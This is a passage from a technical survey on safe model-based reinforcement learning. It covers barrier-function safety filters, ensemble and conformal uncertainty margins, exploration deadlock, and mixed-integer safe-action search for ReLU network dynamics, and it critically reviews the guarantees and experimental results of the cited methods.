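Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three tasks with speed limits: Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The baselines were TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, which limit the expected total cost, here to zero. They trained each method for a million steps with five random seeds. CAPSULE had fewer violations than the baselines on all three tasks, and far fewer on Walker, but every method had many on HalfCheetah. Its rewards were comparable to the baselines', although TRPO-Lag earned more on Hopper and Walker by breaking the limit more often. The paper plots the violations as curves and gives no counts.

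These results come from evaluation runs after each policy update, so they do not count any violations during exploration or while collecting the million offline transitions. CAPSULE's probabilistic guarantee applies to the learned model when the predicted noise is correct and the filter uses no slack. No result bounds the difference between the ensemble's dynamics and the robot's, and the ensemble stays fixed as the policy moves to new states.

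### Planning with randomly chosen members

Kaypak and colleagues' method, PECTS, uses a probabilistic ensemble to plan 25 or 40 steps ahead. It generates many candidate action sequences and simulates each one with a set of particles, which are copies of the current state. At every step, each particle moves according to a randomly chosen member, and that member's prediction must satisfy

h(μ_m) − L √(tr Σ_m) ≥ (1 − η) h(s).

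Here μ_m and Σ_m are the predicted mean and covariance of the next state, and L is the Lipschitz constant of h. The subtracted term allows for noise, which can make the average of h over the possible next states lower than h at the average state.

If any particle fails, PECTS replaces the actions up to that point with the beginning of a sequence that passed. It executes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Requiring every particle to pass is nearly the same as requiring every ensemble member to pass. If the first action fails under one of five members, all 20 particles would miss that member only 1.2% of the time. After five failed searches, a recovery mode ignores the reward and tries to regain a surplus in the barrier condition.

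Besides the dynamics, PECTS learns h from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. Kaypak and colleagues tested it on two tasks, following a circle and reaching a goal, each with three simulated vehicles. One baseline, PETS+SC, plans with an ensemble but uses a learned classifier of unsafe states instead of a barrier. The other baselines are safe-learning algorithms without a dynamics model. Each method produced five policies per task, each run for 200 episodes. The table gives the number of unsafe episodes per 1,000.

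| Vehicle and task | PECTS | PETS+SC | PPO-Lag | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 234 |
| Unicycle, goal | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3 | 90 |
| Car, circle | 0 | 105 | 60 | 0 | 147 |
| Car, goal | 0 | 0 | 152 | 5 | 174 |
| Double integrator, circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Double integrator, goal | 0 | 0 | 136 | 16 | 186 |

PECTS was the only method with no unsafe episodes on any of the six tasks. PETS+SC had none on five of them, which suggests that planning with an ensemble accounts for much of the safety. PECTS reached the goal more often than PETS+SC, most clearly with the car (98% against 77%), but PETS+SC earned more reward on all three circle tasks. These results are for trained policies; early in training, PECTS often found no acceptable sequence and had to use its recovery mode.

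The guarantee for the real system depends on the inequality ν ≥ r from *How model error breaks a per-step safety guarantee*, where ν is the surplus and r is the largest effect of model error. If this holds at every step, Kaypak and colleagues can bound the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps. An older bound uses only the fact that their h lies between −1 and 1, while their new bound also accounts for how rarely Gaussian noise causes a large drop in h.

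For the unicycle's noise and a starting value of h = 0.1, the older bound gives 92% over 25 steps, and the new one gives less than 0.1%. But 25 steps last only half a second, and episodes in these tests last up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Over 50 steps, the new bound rises to about 36%, because it depends on the starting value through (1 − η)ᴷh, which falls from 0.28h to 0.08h. The calculation also uses the true noise distribution, which a learning agent does not know, and no experiment establishes that ν ≥ r on the real system.

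### When the members agree and are wrong

All these methods except the direct error estimator use some form of predicted spread to indicate error. Members of an ensemble usually share their training data and architecture, so they can share a mistake. For example, five networks that take only the state as input cannot represent the error of a fast motor. If past data come mostly from driving at 0.5 m/s, the networks increasingly agree on the error for that speed, and they are all wrong at 1 m/s. *Biased Dreams* (2026) states that agreement indicates an accurate model only if the model has enough capacity to represent the dynamics.

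Maximising reward can make such errors more harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising a policy against a learned model can steer the policy towards regions where the model is inaccurate.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well ensemble disagreement predicts error in RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U reduces the policy's reward where its five ensemble members disagree. Over 100 predicted steps, disagreement correlated strongly with the size of the errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a correct normal distribution. Even at a single step, the share was 16%, and the standard deviation had to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68%.

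Adjusting the weight of a reward penalty can compensate for a constant scale error in σ. A barrier filter, however, subtracts βσ in the units of h, so the same error makes the margin too small. Under Singh's one-step factor, a nominal β of 2 would act like a β of 0.3.

Part of the cause is that RWM-U's members share 89% of their parameters. Networks trained independently did better, but their squared errors were still 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for Singh's own ensembles with shared parameters. This comparison used only four test trajectories.

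The noise estimate had a separate fault. RWM-U's training compares a random sample from the predicted distribution with the observed outcome, so the expected loss is (μ − y)² + s², which is lowest when the predicted noise s is zero. A margin based only on this noise would therefore vanish. CAPSULE avoids this by using the likelihood loss given earlier. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the size of the shortfall may differ in other settings.

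On unfamiliar data, ensemble disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 on data from task policies, but only 0.027 on data from random actions. *UNIQ* (2026) is more favourable, describing disagreement as low near the training data and high away from them. These accounts can both be true, since disagreement may be higher on unfamiliar data overall without showing which unfamiliar predictions are worst. *UNIQ* also calibrates disagreement, noting that its scale depends on the task.

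### Calibrating the margin on held-out data

One remedy, conformal prediction, is to choose β from errors on transitions that the networks did not train on. Each transition's score is its shortfall in h (the predicted value minus the actual one) divided by σ. With 99 scores, β is the 95th smallest. If the next transition is exchangeable with these 99, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so the margin covers its shortfall with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the networks are inaccurate and the errors are not normally distributed.

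Data are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Consecutive steps of one run are not exchangeable because their errors are related, so one may have to count whole runs instead of steps. Singh rescaled the released RWM-U model's spread using nine episodes and tested the result on a tenth. This restored the 68% coverage, but large errors were too common, with only 84% of errors at 100 steps within two standard deviations instead of 95%. Results were mixed on episodes that Singh's own models had not seen.

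A policy that changes during training also breaks exchangeability, because it takes the robot to states unlike those in the calibration data. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, point out that the margin also affects the errors. A smaller margin lets the filter choose different actions, whose errors may be larger than the errors used to choose the margin.

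Some conformal margins for barriers do not address dynamics error. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) calibrates a learned h for systems with known dynamics and bounds the share of sampled states where h fails its conditions. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses an ensemble to predict how safe different barrier settings would be. It rejects settings for which the networks' disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold, but does not subtract that disagreement from h.

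### Updating the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference increases the margin after an error exceeds it and reduces it otherwise. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses this method to decide when to switch from the ordinary policy to a learned safe one. The guarantee concerns an average over time, so a robot with a 10% target could meet it with 900 good steps in open space followed by 100 bad ones beside the wall.

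Trakas and colleagues instead start with a large margin that is known to be safe and test whether smaller ones are enough. Each candidate margin has an evidence score that starts at 1. In their example, the score rises by 5% when the shortfall in h stays within the candidate margin and falls by 45% when it does not. They certify a candidate when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 successes in a row. If the true chance of exceeding the margin were 10% or more at every step, the probability of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. This bound holds no matter how often one checks the score, and it does not require exchangeable data.

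The certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point during the test. To use the margin later, the filter needs a known limit on how much the risk can rise as the state, the action and the disturbances change. The initial margin must also cover every error and leave an acceptable action at every state. Under these assumptions, the risk of violating the true system's barrier condition stays below a set limit at every step, with a chosen confidence.

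Trakas and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze, with a risk limit of 30% per step. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit at least once in 99.5% of runs, and quantile tracking, a related method, did so in 65.5%. None of the new method's variants exceeded it in any run. With detailed knowledge of the obstacles' geometry, one variant roughly halved the average margin and shortened the trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The variant with the simplest risk limits kept 97% of the margin in the same setting and saved no time.

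A 30% limit per step gives almost no assurance over a long run. Certificates also become less useful as the robot moves away from the conditions in which it obtained them, so it must return to the large margin in unfamiliar places. That margin may keep it from collecting the data it needs there. Dyna-SAuR addresses this problem in *When safety margins block the data that would shrink them*.

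## When safety margins block the data that would shrink them

Exploration deadlock occurs when the uncertainty margin rules out the actions whose data would reduce the uncertainty. An agent with little data has a wide margin, which leaves few allowed actions. The agent then collects data mostly where its model is already good, so the margin stays wide everywhere else.

### How the loop closes

The robot at the wall can get caught in this loop while remaining safe. After the single measurement at 1 m, and with β = 2, the filter allows no approach once the gap is below about 58 cm. If the slide were known exactly, the robot could still approach at 0.38 m/s at that gap. The robot can reverse, so it always has an allowed action, but most new measurements come from floor where the slide is already known. If the residual is smooth, each measurement at the edge of the known region also narrows the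 margin just beyond it, so the robot can advance gradually, but only if the reward or the algorithm sends it to the edge.

In a more serious deadlock, no action passes the safety test. This happens in the braking example with a gain variance of 0.36 as the car nears the obstacle. Measuring the brakes' effect could make an action pass again, but the car would have to brake to measure it, and every braking effort fails the test.

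An agent can reach this point even with a large data set. Castañeda and colleagues describe a car that is still far from the vehicle in front. The barrier condition doesn't restrict the car yet, so the controller pursues its target speed, and the data contain only commands that serve this goal. The predictions for these commands become very accurate, but the effect of braking remains uncertain. When the car catches up and has to brake, the program has no solution. Driving longer in the same way would not have helped. The robot that always passed the same spot at a commanded 0.5 m/s had the same problem.

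Kushwaha and Biron list restricted exploration among the open problems of barrier-based learning. They consider methods that enlarge the safe set during exploration to be less developed for barrier functions than for Lyapunov functions.

### Why an agent must know something beforehand

No algorithm can escape every deadlock without prior knowledge, as an example with two models shows. Suppose the floor makes the robot slide towards the wall at 0.2 m/s, and the robot has only ever coasted with its motor off. Nobody knows which way round the motor is wired. A positive command u drives the robot away from the wall in model A and towards it in model B:

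A: dh/dt = −0.2 + u

B: dh/dt = −0.2 − u

Every recorded command is zero, so both models fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. At the wall, where h = 0, the barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0. This means u ≥ 0.2 under model A and u ≤ −0.2 under model B, so no command satisfies the condition under both models.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the algorithm has the same data in both cases and so chooses a command with the same probabilities. Its probabilities of choosing a safe command under A and under B therefore add up to at most 1. So in at least one case, it violates the condition with probability at least one half.

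One metre from the wall, the robot can safely test which model is correct. With α(h) equal to h per second, the barrier condition allows it to approach at up to 1 m/s at that distance. A command of 0.1 m/s for a tenth of a second moves the robot 1 cm closer under model A and 3 cm closer under model B, a difference that a position sensor accurate to a few millimetres can detect.

Even this test depends on prior knowledge. The robot must know an upper limit on the motor's strength, because otherwise a small command might carry it across the whole metre. It must also be able to measure the result and respond before it reaches the wall. Finally, it has to assume that the motor works the same way 10 cm from the wall as it does at 1 m. For a general residual, the corresponding assumption is smoothness.

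### Testing the brakes early

Castañeda and colleagues' 2022 algorithm checks for a backup direction, a direction of action that the data establish will increase h, before the controller needs one. The engineer sets a threshold slightly below zero, and at each step the controller uses the current state and data to calculate λ†, which is negative if such a direction exists (see *When a tightened constraint still has a solution*).

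- If λ† is below the threshold, the controller solves the cone program and applies the result.
- If λ† has reached the threshold, the controller applies an action in the backup direction, measures its effect and adds the measurement to the data.

The controller also records a measurement at regular intervals, whatever action it is taking, to improve its performance.

At the threshold, λ† is still negative, so a strong enough backup action satisfies the tightened condition. The test reduces performance somewhat but does not violate the safety condition. Its measurement reduces the uncertainty about the backup direction, and λ† falls again.

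Castañeda and colleagues prove recursive feasibility: λ† stays negative throughout the run, so the program has a solution at every state the system visits. They conclude that the safe set is forward invariant for the real system with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability does not fall with each new measurement because their confidence bound is uniform. The theorem covers only the period for which the controlled system has a unique solution, and the proof shows that this period is longer than zero but not how long it is.

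The theorem assumes that the function h is a valid barrier for the real system and that the action directly affects h's rate of change at every state. It also assumes that the predicted effect of the action never vanishes during the run and that a new measurement does not cancel the previous backup direction. The nominal model, the barrier and the Gaussian-process predictions must also be smooth.

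Finally, λ† must be negative at the start, so the car needs a first backup direction. Without data, that direction must come from the nominal model and the kernel. With one action, the nominal effect on h must be more than β prior standard deviations from zero, which means the engineer already knows its sign. The robot with the unknown wiring does not meet this requirement.

The simulation used the same target speed and lead-vehicle speed as the 2021 cruise-control test. The car started with no recorded data, driving at 20 m/s, 100 m behind the lead vehicle. On the open road, λ† repeatedly approached zero because accelerating revealed little about braking. Each time, the car braked briefly and recorded the result. It stayed safe when it caught up with the lead vehicle.

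Without these tests, a controller that recorded data only at regular intervals let the car become unsafe. Its λ† soon became positive, and the program had no solution once the barrier condition began to restrict the car. When the full algorithm started with an informative data set, it kept the car safe and never had to test the brakes. The paper shows one run for each method.

### Limiting the test action

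Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, object that this scheme may require arbitrarily strong test actions. The proof makes the action as large as needed to reduce the uncertainty, but real brakes have a limit. They also object that it may require infinitely many tests in a finite time (Zeno behaviour), because a test may bring λ† only just below the threshold, and λ† can return to it almost immediately. No computer could carry out such a sequence, so the continuous-time proof does not easily carry over to a digital controller.

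Their own method applies to systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u),

where A and b are known and f and g are not. The gain g must be at least some known positive number. For a car, this means that a forward force always accelerates it by at least a known amount per newton. The assumption settles the question of the wiring in advance, and only the size of the effect remains to be learned.

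The filter has a solution if the predicted gain μ_g exceeds βσ_g, so that the confidence interval for g excludes zero. This condition is the counterpart of a negative λ†, and it also allows Lederer and colleagues to replace the cone program with a quadratic program. The data must keep the ratio μ_g/(βσ_g) above 1. In their simulation, the controller tests the system when the ratio falls to 1.2, applying an action strong enough to restore it to at least 1.7.

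The required strength follows from how much a single measurement reveals. A measurement gives only the sum f + gu plus noise. Let s_f and s_g be the standard deviations of f and g before any data, and σₙ that of the noise. After a measurement with action u, the variance of g at that state is at most

s_g² (s_f² + σₙ²) / (s_f² + σₙ² + s_g²u²).

For the robot at the wall, take a drift uncertainty of 0.2 m/s, a gain uncertainty of 0.4 and measurement noise of 0.05 m/s.

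| Size of test command (m/s) | Standard deviation of the gain afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

A zero command reveals nothing about the gain, and a weak one reveals little because its effect is hard to tell from drift. Solving the formula for u gives the smallest command that brings the standard deviation down to a target σ\*:

u = √((s_f² + σₙ²)(1/σ\*² − 1/s_g²)).

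Suppose β = 2 and the gain is known to be at least 0.5. A ratio of 1.7 then requires σ\* = 0.093, and a command of about 2.2 m/s is enough. The controller applies it in the direction that increases h.

The paper's formula omits a division by s_g, which is 0.0004 in the simulation, so its result is too small by a factor of 2,500. The proof also allows βσ_g to be as large as the minimum gain divided by 1.7, but its inequality requires dividing by 2.7. With the larger limit, the ratio after a test could be as low as 0.7, and the filter might have no solution. Correcting both errors doesn't change the method, but it requires a stronger test action.

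The gap between 1.2 and 1.7 excludes Zeno behaviour. After a test, the ratio has to fall by 0.5 before the next one. This takes at least 0.5 divided by the ratio's maximum rate of change, which is limited by smoothness assumptions.

Lederer and colleagues also cover a digital controller that holds each action for T seconds. It tests as soon as the ratio reaches 1.7. T must be short enough that the ratio cannot fall below 1.2 before the next check. The filter subtracts an additional margin, proportional to T, to account for motion between checks. This margin grows roughly with the square of the largest allowed action, because strong actions move the state faster and make the condition more sensitive to the state. The actuators must be strong enough for the test action, but raising the action limit may require a shorter T.

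In a cruise-control simulation with the same speeds as before, the car stayed safe with 116 data points and settled close to the minimum distance of 25.2 m. The test actions stopped after about 13 seconds, when the car had almost settled. A controller that updated its model at regular intervals without test actions had no solution after about 6 seconds.

With T = 0.01 s, the digital version needed 77 tests. The car stayed safe but kept a longer distance, and it never reached its target speed, even on the open road, because the larger margin turned some of the test actions into braking. With T = 0.0001 s, the car behaved almost as it did in continuous time.

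The safety theorem guarantees safety between one model update and the next with probability at least 1 − δ. The model from each update needs its own error bound, so over N updates the union bound lowers the guaranteed probability to 1 − Nδ. With the simulation's δ of 0.01, this guarantees nothing for the run with 116 data points and 23% for the run with 77 tests. A guarantee of 95% over 116 updates would require a δ of about 0.0004. A δ this small is practical because β grows slowly as δ falls.

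### Exploring after the filter fails

Both methods need to know the sign of some action's effect in advance. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) does not need this knowledge, and it accepts that the filter may have no solution for a while. It uses a rule from bandit problems.

For each action, the learned model gives lower and upper confidence bounds on dh/dt. The filter requires the lower bound to satisfy the barrier condition. If no action passes, the agent applies the one with the highest upper bound, which would be safest if every action's dh/dt were at its upper bound. It then measures the result, updates the model and tries the filter again.

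Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) refine the rule in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* and prove that the refined version restores a solution in time. They assume that at every state some action satisfies the true barrier condition with a surplus of at least m. The filter requires a surplus of m/2, and exploration begins when no action's lower bound exceeds m/2.

As long as the confidence bounds hold, the truly best action has an upper bound at least m above the barrier condition's requirement, so the highest upper bound is at least that high too. Every lower bound, including the chosen action's, is at most m/2 above the requirement. The chosen action's range is therefore at least m/2 wide, so the agent never measures an action whose effect is already well known.

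Each such measurement provides a minimum amount of information, but for the usual kernels the total available information grows more slowly than the number of measurements. There can therefore be at most N_max such measurements before the filter has a solution again.

The state keeps moving in the meantime, possibly towards danger. To finish before it reaches the boundary, the agent must take measurements at intervals shorter than

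Δt = m / (L_α L_h L_x N_max).

Here L_x is the highest speed of the state, L_h is the most that h can change per unit of state, and L_α is the most that α(h) can change per unit of h. (The theorem prints the inequality the other way round, but the accompanying explanation calls for frequent sampling.)

For the robot at the wall, let α(h) be h per second, the top speed 1 m/s and m = 0.2 m/s. The robot then has 0.2 seconds in total to explore. If it needs up to N_max = 40 measurements, it must take one every 5 milliseconds. Halving m would at least quadruple N_max and halve the available time, so the robot would have to sample at least eight times as fast.

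The 2023 version starts exploring only when the filter has no solution, and it sets the sampling interval according to the value of h at that moment. If this happens close to the boundary, the robot must sample extremely fast. The later version keeps a reserve of m/2, so exploration starts earlier and the engineer can fix the interval in advance.

The bandit rule can handle the robot with the unknown wiring, provided the robot starts far enough from the wall. The agent applies a strong command in one of the two directions. If the direction is wrong, the robot moves towards the wall for one interval, and the measurement then reveals the wiring.

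To handle the unknown sign, the method needs a known barrier function with surplus m, a speed limit, a norm bound on the dynamics and fast sampling. The robot must also start well inside the safe set. Capone and colleagues say their experiments had no prior measurements of the dynamics, but they used ten data points to fit the kernels.

They tested the method in simulation on a car and a quadrotor flying near the ground, without giving the agent information about how its actions affected either machine. The sampling interval was 10 microseconds. Both machines stayed safe, and the filter regained a lasting solution after about 6 seconds for the car and 2 seconds for the quadrotor.

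In another test with 100 starting states, the optimistic rule failed less often than random exploratory actions, though both methods failed at low sampling rates. In the 2023 paper, Capone and colleagues chose the 10-microsecond interval by hand because the theoretical value can be very conservative. Even this interval is impractical for a real car, since solving one cone program on Castañeda and colleagues' laptop took about 740 times as long. In simulation, the car's motion can be paused while the solver runs.

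### Learning to avoid uncertainty

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* addresses larger systems for which no barrier function is available. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, learns both the dynamics and the filter. A probabilistic ensemble predicts the next state, and a prediction counts as certain if its spread is below a threshold. The filter learns to avoid failure, as well as states or actions for which the ensemble is uncertain.

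This training takes place entirely inside the learned model. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each simulated step in the safe and certain region. Leaving the region brings a large penalty and ends the episode. A smaller penalty discourages unnecessary restrictions. In each state, the filter outputs a linear inequality that separates allowed from forbidden actions.

An ordinary margin applies to the next step, whereas this filter learns from long simulated runs. It can therefore avoid a state that is still well understood but would soon lead to one where no action has a predictable result.

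The allowed region grows in cycles. In each cycle, the algorithm trains the ensemble on the available data, trains a new filter inside the ensemble, and then trains a policy on the real system with that filter in place. The new data make more of the ensemble's predictions certain, so the next filter can allow a larger region.

Dyna-SAuR requires a specification of which states count as failures and initial data that cover a region where the system can stay safe. It has no theorem guaranteeing safety on the real system. Its definition of safety covers only a limited number of steps in the learned model, and an ensemble can assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction (see *Neural ensembles and Bayesian networks as sources of the margin*).

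The paper reports ten training runs on each of two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a distant position without dropping the pole. The initial data were far from the goal, so the certain region had to expand a long way. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure during training and earned the highest return of the safe-learning methods.

On Walker, a walking robot with 17 state variables and six actions, its return was about the same as PPO-Lag's. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods. These counts exclude failures in the initial data and in an equal amount of pretraining for the other safe-learning methods. An algorithm that ignored safety had a higher return than any of the safe methods.

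On Walker, the certain region expanded less than on CartPole, and the return started high but barely improved. The paper lists the difficulty of expanding the region efficiently in many dimensions as a limitation. The method doesn't reward the agent for going to the edge of the certain region, so the agent gets there only through the task's reward and random exploration. On Walker, the filter may therefore prevent most failures while still blocking some of the data that would shrink its safety margins.

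### Accepting slack or a few failures

A slack variable, as in RL-CBF, also lets an agent act and learn from the result when no action satisfies the barrier condition with its safety margin included. But the optimization program chooses the action that violates this condition least, and the agent may learn nothing from it.

The robot with the unknown wiring is an extreme case. A Gaussian process trained only on zero commands predicts that the motor has no effect on average, with an uncertainty that grows with the command, so the zero command has the smallest shortfall. The program keeps the motor off while the robot slides into the wall, and every new transition adds only more zero-command data. The bandit rule adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, so it would choose the strongest command available.

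Slack can break the deadlock if the agent has some idea of the action's effect. In the braking example with v = −1 and a gain variance of 0.36, the smallest shortfall is at a braking effort of about 1.26. A noise-free measurement there would reduce the standard deviation of the gain from 0.6 to 0.33. If the predicted effect stayed at 1, λ† would become negative and the program would have a solution again. However, h may fall without limit in the meantime unless the slack has a known bound. Kushwaha and Biron add that engineers choose slack penalties ad hoc and that slack may hide systematic model errors.

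An engineer can also permit a limited number of failures, as Castañeda and colleagues did in their 2021 test. Failures provide information that a cautious agent may be unable to obtain. For example, one collision would reveal the robot's wiring. In a simulator, a failure uses only computing time. An engineer might also accept one collision from a slow robot with a padded bumper instead of taking measurements every few milliseconds, but a car on a public road cannot learn to brake this way.

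## Choosing safe actions under ReLU dynamics with mixed-integer programming

Most of the filters described so far need a dynamics model that is linear in the action, which an ordinary neural network is not. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, because each unit outputs max(0, input) and the prediction stays linear as long as no unit switches on or off. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can search all the linear pieces for the best safe action. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) combined this search with a barrier condition. They present their method, MIND-SIS, as the first to compute safe actions for neural-network dynamics.

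### Safe actions on both sides of a pole

With control-affine dynamics and a linear h, the actions that meet one barrier condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under a network model, they can form several separate regions. Suppose a robot is heading for a pole, and the action u steers it from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). With h = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the next value of h must be at least 0.45. A network with two units predicts

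h(next) = 0.2 + 0.5 max(0, u) + max(0, −u).

The robot must steer left by at least 0.25 or right by at least 0.5. If the policy proposes u = 0.1, the nearest allowed action is u = −0.25.

A method that follows the slope finds a different answer. At u = 0.1, steering further right raises the predicted h, so the search ends at 0.5. If steering were limited to 0.4 on the right, the search would find no safe action, even though a left turn would satisfy the barrier condition.

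*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes such a local filter. The filter approximates the next value of h linearly around the proposed action, using the slope of a learned dynamics model, and calculates the correction in closed form. The paper warns that an inaccurate slope can send the correction in an inconsistent direction. Its alternative is to learn a safety function of both state and action, as He and colleagues do.

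### One unit as four inequalities

The exact search uses an encoding from network verification. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used the encoding to determine whether small changes to an image could change a network's classification. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) planned actions with mixed-integer programs built from learned ReLU dynamics.

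The first step is to find the range of each unit's input. Suppose a unit receives s = 2u + 1, and u lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses the extreme values of u to give a range from −1 to 3. A unit whose range has no negative values always passes its input on unchanged, and one whose range has no positive values always outputs zero. This unit can do either, so the program includes a variable b for it that must be 0 or 1.

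For an input s between l and m, four inequalities describe the output y:

y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s − l(1 − b), y ≤ mb.

With l = −1 and m = 3, the last two become y ≤ s + 1 − b and y ≤ 3b.

- If b = 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force the output to be zero, and y ≥ s permits this only when s is at most zero.
- If b = 1, then y ≥ s and y ≤ s force the output to equal the input, and y ≥ 0 permits this only when s is at least zero.

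At s = 2, setting b = 0 would require y to be both at least 2 and at most 0, so b must be 1 and y = 2. At s = −0.5, only b = 0 is possible, and y = 0. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the inequalities reproduce a unit exactly whenever its range is valid. Lan (2024) points out in *Efficient model predictive control for nonlinear systems modelled by deep neural networks* that the range may be wider than necessary.

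A range that is too narrow causes errors. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (2023) gets its ranges by passing recorded data through the network, but a new action may take a unit outside them. If the data had given a range of −1 to 1 for the unit above, the inequality y ≤ b would rule out every action with u > 0, including safe ones. If the input had never been positive in the data, a program that fixed the output at zero would mispredict the next state. Interval arithmetic avoids both problems because it covers every allowed input.

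### The barrier constraint and the objective

Wei and Liu's network predicts the rate of change f(x, u) of the state, so the next state is x + f(x, u)Δt. Their barrier condition, with the sign reversed to match h, is

h(next state) ≥ min{0, h(x) + γΔt}.

Inside the safe set, this is the barrier condition with η = 1. From an unsafe state, h must rise by γΔt per step until it reaches zero. Because h may be curved, the program uses its slope at the current state instead:

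∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ min{−h(x)/Δt, γ}.

The current state is known, so the right-hand side of the barrier constraint is a constant and the constraint is linear in the network's output. The complete program solves for the action and for the inputs, outputs and binary variables of all units. It minimizes the distance between the next state and a reference state, subject to the network's equations, the barrier constraint and the action limits.

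For reinforcement learning, one can replace the tracking objective with the usual ½‖u − u_RL‖² and leave the constraints as they are. For the robot at the pole and a proposal of 0.1, the solver would compare these cases:

| b for max(0, u) | b for max(0, −u) | Allowed actions | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 or further left | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 or further right | 0.40 |
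| 0 | 0 | none | – |
| 1 | 1 | none | – |

It would choose −0.25, the best action under the network.

Wei and Liu test only tracking, with a fixed network and no policy or reward. A learning agent could find this filter difficult because its output can jump. Changing the proposal from 0.12 to 0.13 switches the output from a left turn of 0.25 to a right turn of 0.5. Abrupt corrections also hampered learning in some of Emam and colleagues' runs.

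### Tuning the barrier beforehand

An exact search is no use if no action passes. Distance alone is not a valid barrier for a vehicle controlled by acceleration and turning rate, so Wei and Liu use

h = dᵖ − d_minᵖ + qv − c.

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the minimum distance, and v is the rate of change of d, which is negative when the vehicle approaches the obstacle. An evolutionary algorithm tunes p, q and c offline. It draws candidate settings from a normal distribution, counts the sampled states that have no passing action under each candidate, and shifts the distribution towards the best candidates.

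The paper's hand-tuned barrier h uses p = 2, q = 1 and c = 0.1. Suppose the vehicle drives straight at an obstacle at its top speed of 2, can brake at 4 per second, and must stay at least 0.5 away. It can stop within 0.5 units of distance. The barrier reaches zero at d = 1.53, which leaves enough room to stop. But d² is then falling by 6.1 per second, while full braking raises v by only 4 per second, so h falls even under full braking and no action satisfies the barrier condition.

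The learned barrier has p = 0.172, q = 4.107 and c = 0.447. Full braking raises qv by 16.4 per second, while dᵖ falls by at most about 0.6 per second outside the minimum distance, so full braking always raises h there. The drawback is a smaller safe set. By the published formula, even a stationary vehicle has a negative h within about 5.4 units of the obstacle, and the space extends only 10 units in each direction.

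The algorithm checks only sampled states, so Wei and Liu prove a result about the states in between. Let every state lie within a distance D of some sample, and let each sample have an action that passes with a surplus of at least

L_h (1 + L_f Δt) D,

where L_h and L_f limit how fast h and f can change from one state to another. Applying the same action at the nearby state changes the next value of h by at most this surplus, so the action passes there too. The proof overlooks that the required value of h can also differ between the two states. Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, include the missing term, which raises the surplus by another L_h D.

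Wei and Liu tuned the collision-avoidance barrier on 40,000 sampled states. If that many states formed a regular grid over the whole four-dimensional state space, D would be about 0.7. Since the learned h changes by up to 4.1 per unit of speed, the theorem would require a surplus of at least 2.9. The paper reports that every sampled state had a passing action, but it doesn't report whether any had a surplus that large. Halving D would take 16 times as many samples, and each additional state variable would double that factor. Wei and Liu list this exponential growth as a limitation.

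Replacing h with its linear approximation requires another margin to cover the error. Wei and Liu bound this error by 2L_h MΔt, where M is the greatest speed of the state. This is twice the most that h can change in one step. For the robot at the wall with a top speed of 1 m/s, the margin is 20 cm, even though h = z is linear and the approximation is exact. At 5 cm from the wall, the filter would require the robot to retreat 15 cm in one step, but the robot can move only 10 cm. Hu and colleagues' bound depends on the curvature of h, so it is zero for a linear barrier, and halving the time step cuts it to a quarter.

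### The tracking and safety tests

Wei and Liu trained their networks on a simulated unicycle with four state variables and two actions. Network I has three layers of 50 units, network II has three layers of 100 units, and network III has four layers of 50 units. In the first test, the controller had to follow 500 waypoints with no safety constraint. Wei and Liu generated the waypoints by running the network with random actions, so a perfect solution always existed.

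They compared the mixed-integer program with random shooting, which tries many random actions and keeps the best, and with Ipopt, a standard nonlinear solver. The tracking errors below are for network I, and the other two networks had almost the same errors.

| Method | Mean tracking error | Time, network I (s) | Time, network II (s) | Time, network III (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.364 | 0.838 | 1.235 |
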